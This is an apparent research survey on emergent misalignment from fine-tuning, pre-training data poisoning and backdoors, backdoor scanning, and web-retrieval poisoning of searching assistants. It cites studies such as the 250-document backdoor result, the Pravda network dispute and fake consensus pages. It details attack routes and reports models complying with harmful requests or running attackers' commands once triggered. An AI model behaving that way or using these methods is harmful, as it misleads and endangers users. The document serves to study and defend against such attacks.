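Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning does not change the model's whole persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training data. The less similar the prompt, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They found no such pattern when they instead used a system prompt to ask for an evil character. The internal changes also differed between datasets. In the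 model Olmo, the direction of the change for medical advice closely resembled the one for financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical) but not the one for insecure code (−0.04).

The two results may be compatible. Nadaf looked for a representation that exists before training, while Li and colleagues compared the changes that training makes. A model could have a malicious persona available and use it mainly in conversations that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues describe something similar, which they call conditional personas.

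A second account centers on intent. The experiment with a benign purpose supports it, but Nadaf's attempt to reproduce the contrast gave mixed results. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the same step on the educational version. The difference was about 7% of the push the two steps shared. After full training, however, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Stated intent seems to make a large difference in GPT-4o on ordinary questions, but not in every model.

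Schreiber and Goldstein focus instead on the training process, arguing that the model first learns the task and then, if training continues, carries what it learned into other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. When they trained a model on risky financial advice, none of the learning-rate schedules they tried let it learn the advice equally well with clearly less misalignment. This agrees with the medical results and suggests that early stopping works best when the task has little to do with the harm.

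Zhang and colleagues also trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted, to a lesser degree. Bad intent can hardly explain why the upvoted answers had this effect. When researchers don't subtract the effect of training on harmless data, ordinary erosion of safety training probably contributes to some of the results they report as emergent misalignment.

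Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested these explanations on different models and datasets, so nobody can yet say which is right. The explanations also partly answer different questions. A persona could explain how a narrow lesson reaches other subjects, even if the amount of training determines how far it spreads and the apparent intent determines which data triggers the spread.

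### GPT-4chan

Fine-tuning had produced a notorious chatbot, GPT-4chan, before any of this research. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released it in June 2022. He made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the 4chan board whose users had baited Tay. He then let bots running the model post on the same board without telling its users. By his count they wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, many of them racist or otherwise abusive.

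Kilcher disclosed the model and the data, so the source of the abuse is clear, unlike with Tay. The model wrote just the sort of posts it had trained on, so this was not emergent misalignment. GPT-J also had no safety training for the fine-tuning to remove. Kilcher got the behaviour he wanted, but it was far from what EleutherAI had released GPT-J for.

Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The site restricted access and then blocked downloads, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. EleutherAI's own model was unchanged, so it had nothing to repair, and it could not recall the altered copies. If Kilcher had trained the model through a hosted service, the host could have switched it off for everyone.

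### Safeguards when the developer hosts the training

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can refuse a customer's data, stop a training run or withhold the finished model. With open weights, whoever trains the model can take the same precautions, but the developer can't require them to.

Screening the data works best against openly harmful examples, such as the ten that Qi and colleagues used. It is much less useful against erosion, because the data contains nothing harmful to find. Insecure code falls in between, since a scanner could detect many of the flaws. But Betley and colleagues warn that the training data need not contain the kinds of harm the model later produces. A host that screened their 6,000 code examples for violent or hateful text would find none.

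Screening can also remove training examples that look harmless but weaken the model's safety. Bach and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on four tasks in turn. After training on all the data, harmful requests succeeded 16.6% of the time. Keeping only the examples with a medium effect on the model's weights cut this to 6.0%. Keeping only those with the weakest effect cut it to 3.0% but lowered task performance by 1.8 points. Anyone who runs the training can screen data this way, including a company working with open weights, but customers of a hosted service usually can't because they need the weights to calculate each example's effect.

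Monitoring checkpoints has the same limitation. OpenAI's service gave Schreiber and Goldstein no intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they could only change the learning rate and test the result. The host could run the tests itself or give customers the checkpoints, as Schreiber and Goldstein recommend.

A host can also test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI appears to do this, since a March 2026 thread on its developer forum concerns a fine-tuning job that failed during a "moderation eval" of refusals. Such a test is suited to detecting the deliberate removal of safeguards, but it could easily miss emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the GPT-4o trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the original.

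Testers therefore need innocent questions as well, including some that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when a system prompt told the model to put its answer in a Python template. With that prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. A company that checked the model with only the usual questions would have passed it, and its programmers might then have received misaligned answers when they used it for code.

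The same experiments suggest that further training may not repair a model. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations could pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. This also suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions, but prompts that resembled the instruction could bring it back. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none removed the problem. It is safer to return to the original weights and train again on better data.

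Fewer developers may be able to apply these safeguards in future. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, self-serve fine-tuning closed to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Customers who still want to fine-tune may switch to open weights, where no host checks their data.

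### Making open weights harder to retrain

A developer that publishes weights has to build in any protection before release. One approach, sometimes called immunisation, is to strengthen the safety training so that later fine-tuning weakens it less, or to remove harmful abilities from the model. But attackers have a large advantage because they can try different data and learning rates for as long as they like without anyone seeing their failures. Li and colleagues tested defences from their survey of fine-tuning security and found that those designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks at another.

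Teaching a model knowledge it never had is harder than undoing protection added after pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological weapons from the pre-training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than models protected after pre-training. It could still use dangerous information that someone put in its context. This approach suits only specialised knowledge that ordinary users can do without. Removing everything a model would need to write insecure code or abusive posts would also remove much of its ability to program and converse.

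## How much training data must be poisoned to change a model?

Someone who can't fine-tune a model can still influence its weights by planting text where the developer will collect training data. In experiments published in October 2025, about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a simple hidden behaviour. More complicated behaviour seems to need far more text, and later training often weakens it. Nobody has publicly shown that planted pre-training text corrupted a deployed language model.

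### Backdoors and false beliefs

Some poisoning plants a backdoor, with a trigger such as a rare string of characters. Other poisoning changes what a model says about a subject without any trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, called this second kind belief manipulation and tested it alongside three backdoors. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Whenever the trigger appeared, the backdoors made the models write gibberish, repeat private text from their context, or comply with harmful requests. Belief manipulation made the models favour one product over another or get a fact wrong, as when one answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

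A false belief affects everyone who asks about the subject, but it is easier to find than a backdoor because a tester only has to ask the right question. A backdoored model answers the same question normally unless the question includes the trigger.

### From web page to weights

A planted document has to get through several steps before it can affect anyone, and something can stop it at each one.

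| Step | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A website displays the text | Moderators, compulsory accounts, limits on automated posting |
| Crawling | A crawler copies the page, and software extracts the text | Integrity checks, delayed copies, software that skips comments |
| Filtering | The text passes checks on language, quality and repetition | Filters, removal of duplicates, automatic rewriting |
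| Training | The model sees enough poisoned text to learn from it | Too few poisoned documents |
| Later training | The behaviour survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Clean examples, especially ones that contradict the planted behaviour |
| Deployment | Someone supplies the trigger or asks about the subject | Scans before release, limits on what the system can do |

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get altered content into training data. Many large datasets were lists of web addresses, and each developer downloaded the pages separately. An attacker could buy a listed domain that had expired and put new content there. The second method used Wikipedia's regular snapshots. If an attacker edited a page just before a snapshot, the copy would include the edit even if a moderator reversed it minutes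 later. The researchers conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

The researchers also added integrity checks to the most popular dataset downloader, so that it can compare each file's digital fingerprint with one recorded earlier and reject a file that has changed. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying pages in random order or waiting until moderators have reversed bad edits.

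Wikipedia, however, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimated how easily an attacker could add text to the Common Crawl portion through the comment sections of ordinary websites.

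The team posted nothing on real sites. They took archived pages, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools used for Dolma 3. The chance that planted text on a randomly chosen page would reach the corpus was

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Rules for features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages with planted text. The English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% of the original set. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Using an AI model to repeatedly reword the comments to get past the filters made no significant difference.

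At a rate of 0.0013, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Automated software could do this. The true number is probably higher, because only 23% of pages with comments had a form open to people without an account, and some sites have spam protection that the archived pages don't show.

Advertisements were not a practical way to poison training data. More than a million advertising slots examined in Common Crawl contained no text adverts, because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that load them.

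### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training data.

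The researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They measured the perplexity of each model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

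The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest corpus was

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the corpus, as in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. Graf and colleagues planted comments that averaged only 38 words, so 250 of them might not be enough.

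The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests. For one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their results, but the measurements themselves also show that extra clean data made little difference.

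Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text in their training data. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the poisoning persist, because training on text without the trigger does little to weaken the model's response to it.

Graf and colleagues' results tentatively suggest that planting false beliefs depends more on the amount of poisoned text than on its share of the training data, even though clean text also discusses the subject. They planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. A 65-million-weight model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-weight model with 0.001% were trained on similar amounts of it, about 260,000 and 280,000 tokens. After pre-training, their preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points respectively.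 Another such pair matched less well (16.0 and 11.2 points), and the researchers did not design the experiment to answer this question.

General damage to a model does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative rise in perplexity was roughly

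Δ ≈ C × ε^a

In a simple theory where training responds smoothly to the poison, the exponent a equals 2, so halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. On this evidence, making a model worse at everything takes more poisoned text as corpora grow, but planting a simple backdoor may not.

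### What later training leaves

The planted behaviour also has to survive the fine-tuning that follows pre-training. The table shows the results for the largest model in each of three studies.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned share | Result after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.1% | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | Did not persist |
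| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion weights | Preference for one company | 0.1% | Up 2.6 points, compared with 19.0 before |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Running an attacker's command after an ordinary trigger | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts, at least once in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Running an attacker's command after a rare trigger | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts, at least once in 32 tries |

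Souly and colleagues did not put their main models through realistic later training. In a separate test, they took models with the German-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-weight model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired it through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

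These examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose them so precisely. But ordinary safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests disappeared, while the one that made it produce gibberish remained even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

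Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a harmful backdoor can last, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer through its command line. The ordinary trigger was text that could already be in the user's request, so an attacker would not have to insert anything when the model was used. For the same trigger and share of poisoned data, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the larger ones.

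Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. Their smallest model kept about 40% of its shift in preference after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, the effect disappeared in the largest model. The two studies differ in the planted behaviour, the wording of the poison and the later training, so it is unclear which trend a much larger model would follow.

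Hu and colleagues' results also show that 250 documents is not a general threshold. In one run, they used 2,500 poisoned documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. With the rare trigger, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model carry out complex data theft. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but haven't tested this. They also note that developers now often add a stage of training on high-quality data between pre-training and fine-tuning, and that its effect on planted behaviour is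 unknown.

### Has anyone corrupted a deployed model this way?

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The later pre-training studies demonstrate the danger on models the researchers poisoned themselves. None traces a deployed model's behaviour to planted pre-training text. The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites and a poisoning group on Reddit have raised concern about real attempts, but a chatbot that repeats planted text may have retrieved it while answering rather than learned it in training.

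The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Poisoned models can pass ordinary tests. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for planted documents. To establish a case convincingly, investigators would need those documents and proof that the developer trained on them, and preferably a comparison with a model trained without them.

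### Filters and provenance records

Filtering is difficult because a simple backdoor needs only a small number of poisoned documents. If a filter catches 90% of an attacker's 2,500 poisoned documents, the other 250 still reach the model.

Strange-looking text is easiest to remove. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, as some developers do to improve their data. Gibberish survived on only 1.2% of the pages, and the trigger for harmful requests on 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3%. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison also consisted of ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to recognise.

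In Graf and colleagues' test, removing duplicates did not affect whether planted comments survived. The tool compared whole documents, and a planted comment is usually a small part of an otherwise unique page. Deduplication should work better against an attacker who publishes the same page on many sites, unless the attacker uses a language model to write a different version for each.

Provenance records show where each document came from and when the developer collected it. Combined with integrity checks, they can reveal that a page has changed since it was added to a dataset, but not that it was poisoned before then. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. They did not test these measures, and discarding comments would lose useful material. If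 a developer later learns that a site was poisoned, provenance records can help identify which checkpoints had already trained on its pages.

### Scanning a finished model

Anyone who has a model's weights can also look for a backdoor directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods developed in a research programme that the US intelligence community started in 2020. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is quick, but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for the input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation, but was arguably more successful. The report concludes that large language models have made traditional detection obsolete, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

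Newer scanners try to narrow the search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that uses a model's tendency to memorise poisoned training data. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of that data, which may include the trigger. It then tests each suspicious fragment for signs of a backdoor, such as a sudden drop in the randomness of the model's output. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

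According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

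*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of finding backdoor triggers on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The simplest method did best. It added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put it on the list of candidates. A real defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary but not every possible phrase, and would also have to know which bad behaviour to look for.

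More elaborate searches never found the planted trigger. They found other text that made the models misbehave, which shows that a model is easy to manipulate but not that anyone poisoned it. The stealthiest attack made models describe a particular person negatively whenever that person came up. A defender searching for trigger phrases wouldn't discover this unless they already suspected that the person was a target. But models with this kind of bias or a planted negative tone sometimes scored up to 10% differently from clean ones on a test of truthfulness, so an unexplained change in such scores can be a useful warning.

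Other methods examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. An attacker who knew the method could train a model to evade it, and Khilar did not find a complete fix.

A developer who finds a backdoor must still remove it. Reese and colleagues describe removing one completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem, because traces may remain after an attempt. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is more reliable, but if the poison entered early in pre-training, the developer must then repeat most of the training.

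## How do planted web pages mislead an AI system that searches?

If an assistant searches the web, planting a false claim on a page can be enough to make the assistant repeat it, even if the page appeared only last week and the claim isn't in the training data. The page needs no hidden instruction, because an assistant that searches is supposed to report what it finds. Only the retrieved text (r in the notation used earlier) changes, while the weights stay the same.

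### From a question to an answer

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, give the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The chatbot produces its answer in four steps:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "Ulvexa side effects children".
2. A search engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them. It returns each page's address and title with a snippet, a short extract of about 25 words, and sometimes the full text.
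3. Software selects what will fit in the context, often by keeping the passages closest in meaning to the question.
4. The model reads the selected text and writes a summary, usually with links to some of the pages.

These steps mostly test whether a page is relevant, not whether it is true. Search engines favour established sites, but an established site can carry a false claim, and some subjects have no established site. If the seller of Ulvexa wrote every page about it, those pages are the best match for the parent's question. Nothing the model learned in training contradicts them, because the name did not exist then. Somebody looking at a list of search results might notice that every page belonged to the same shop, but this is harder to see when the model's answer is a fluent paragraph.

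An attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the page and then repeats the claim:

P(claim in answer) = P(page retrieved) × P(claim repeated | page retrieved)

Some experiments measure the whole product and others only the second factor, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Russian network of websites about a third of the time. The AI Incident Database's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) contains the full report. The network, called Pravda, has about 150 sites that republish, in dozens of languages, material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024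 but has very few readers; one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network's operators were probably writing for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

In October 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put the rate at only 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review). They blamed data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable coverage that a poor source can dominate the search results.

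| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, with combined results | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Subjects | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, five about obscure ones |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious prompts | Yes-or-no questions |
| Number of answers | 450 | 416 |
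| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network's sites | 12% | 8% |

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", as if Ukraine's president had blocked Donald Trump's social network. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots accepted the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and told the chatbot to start with yes or no, which makes the claim easier to deny. A third of NewsGuard's prompts also imitated a propagandist, and some of these tried to get round the chatbots' safeguards. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, told the German broadcaster DW that malicious prompts were more likely to produce false information, but that neutral and leading prompts also produced it.

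Differences in scoring widened the gap. If a chatbot said that unconfirmed reports described a ban, NewsGuard would count the answer as misinformation, but Alyukov and colleagues would probably not. The choice of chatbots may also have mattered. All four brands in the later study were among NewsGuard's ten, but NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the other six raised its figure.

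NewsGuard's audit therefore measures how often chatbots repeat a known false claim without properly rejecting it when prompted by a mix of curious, misled and hostile users. The later study measures how often chatbots confirm such a claim to someone who simply asks. Neither estimates how often ordinary users encounter these claims, because the researchers chose the subjects in advance.

The evidence for data voids comes from which questions produced links to the network. The study by Alyukov and colleagues collected 32 answers to each question. None of the 96 answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, linked to the network. The 34 answers that did link to it were all to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Mainstream news had covered the broad subjects thoroughly, but hardly anyone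 had refuted the obscure stories.

Data voids explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim but never linked to any of the network's sites. It may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots were guessing, because several went wrong on the same questions, but chatbots that guess at a yes-or-no question will often agree by chance.

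A deliberate campaign can also exploit data voids. Alyukov and colleagues think this one didn't target them, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many of them by chance. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and said he had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. The name appeared almost nowhere else online, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. But when NewsGuard asked about the Bucha massacre, which journalists had covered in many languages, every chatbot except DeepSeek's answered correctly.

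Both sides therefore describe much the same mechanism and disagree mainly about how much harm the network does. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this dispute because it sells AI companies a service that debunks false claims.

Neither study shows that the network has affected any model's training data, because both examined only answers, and some of those answers must have come from a search. One chatbot cited an article from the network dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report, and a model already in use could hardly have trained on an article that recent.

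Asking the same questions with search switched off would help detect an effect on training. Anyone checking the training data would have to look beyond the network's own sites, because other sites pass on its material. DFRLab, a group that studies disinformation, reports in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that Wikipedia articles in several languages link to the network.

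### One page in a data void

Guerra and colleagues tested how much a single page on the open web can influence AI answers. They made up 56 harmless claims on subjects with little or no coverage and published one page about each. Some pages defined an invented term, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones". Others attached a false claim to a recent event, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. After 25 days, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers.

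The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. A few of these only listed it as a source, and 40 used it with a warning. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, repeated the planted content as if it were reliable.

A page's visibility to search engines mattered most. The team put some pages on a website more than six years old and others on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand. Together, these pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. Pages on new sites that the team did not submit never appeared. The team wrote them the same way as the others, so those attacks probably failed at retrieval. Adding features that are supposed to appeal to AI systems, such as statistics and citations, made no measurable difference.

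Claims about breaking news succeeded most often and conspiracy theories least often, perhaps because loaded questions make a model more cautious. Sceptical questions drew more warnings but did not significantly reduce how often the planted page appeared. Adding two phrases from the page to a neutral question raised ChatGPT's rate from 28.6% to 39.3%, so an attacker benefits from teaching people which words to search for.

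The 31% assumes that the user is already asking about algorithmic sanctuary zones, so it is not the chance that an ordinary user would be misled. People would ask about these zones only after hearing of them, so an attacker would first have to spread the term, for instance in an online forum. The experiment also did not test well-covered subjects for comparison, so it shows that a data void can be enough for an attack to work, but not that one is necessary.

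### A comment on a page that agents already use

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that subjects with plenty of coverage can be vulnerable too. A deep-research agent runs many searches on one question and writes a long report. These searches often lead back to the same pages, including Reddit discussions where anyone can comment, so running many of them protects the agent less than one might expect. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products.

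The researchers tested three open systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 176 questions about subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Whenever a system retrieved the page they had chosen, their software added about 13 words to the page's snippet, so they posted nothing online. In one test the words praised a Mexican restaurant near Austin that did not exist, and the system's report called it "highly recommended".

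| System | Retrieved the altered page | Mentioned the invented name after retrieving the page | Mentioned the invented name, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product in the formula above. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 gives 0.307. OmniThink resisted best, probably because it keeps only the three passages that most closely match each part of its report, which sometimes leaves out the planted words.

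The snippet test favours the attacker, since a search engine might not include a new comment in its extract. But the attack also worked when the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit discussions. When a system retrieved the discussion, the invented name appeared in 30% to 53% of reports, although the planted words made up less than 4% of the retrieved text. The systems readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service but were less likely to recommend an invented cryptocurrency.

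After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit group about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then simulated one with 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of the reports recommended a compound that did not exist.

Real attacks may succeed less often, because moderators can delete a comment before an agent reads it and because GPT-4o-mini was an old, small model by 2026. The researchers could not attack OpenAI's and Google's agents without putting false claims on the live web, so they only counted those agents' sources. Sites with user-written content made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini's agent but 0.4% of those from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

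### What persuades a model to endorse a page

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) assumed that the planted pages had been retrieved and measured the second factor in the formula. They replaced one to three of the top ten search results with planted ones and checked whether the model recommended the attacker's product or service. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question seven times, once with genuine results and once with each of six manipulations, for a total of 308 runs per model.

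| Manipulation | Success, average of 13 models | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in the page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the snippet but not the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently separate pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A false authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

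Across all six manipulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it 0.8% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 31.4%. Hidden instructions almost always failed, even against Gemini 3 Flash, but false evidence hidden in the same place worked eight times as often. This supports the earlier point that a defence against injected commands can miss false claims.

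Agreement between pages had a particularly strong effect. In a further test of Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing its position in the search results made little difference.

Planted pages could influence an answer even when they failed to get the product recommended. When the pages cited one another, 15% of these answers moved noticeably towards the attacker's aim.

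Guerra and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between their three models. They counted any appearance of the planted page, even with a warning. There was also little else to read on their topics, so even a careful model had few better sources to choose from.

### Jokes, fraud and paid promotion

In the best-known case, in 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. No attacker was involved; Zhang and colleagues trace the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The chatbot Grok had similar trouble in 2025 when it searched for its own surname.

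Members of one Reddit group want to mislead AI systems by poisoning their training data. Their known success came through search instead, when an AI search summary said that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Even a question about someone as famous as Trump can lead into a data void, because journalists cover him closely but have no reason to report that he has not died of rabies.

Criminals can profit from the same weakness by planting fake customer-support numbers for AI systems to find, a practice that became known as "Dark Sourcery" in September 2026. Someone who asks an assistant how to contact a company may then call a fraudster.

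*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped a much larger operation in China, where companies openly sell generative engine optimisation, which involves writing and placing articles so that AI assistants will use them. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast showed one such service getting major assistants to recommend an invented product within days.

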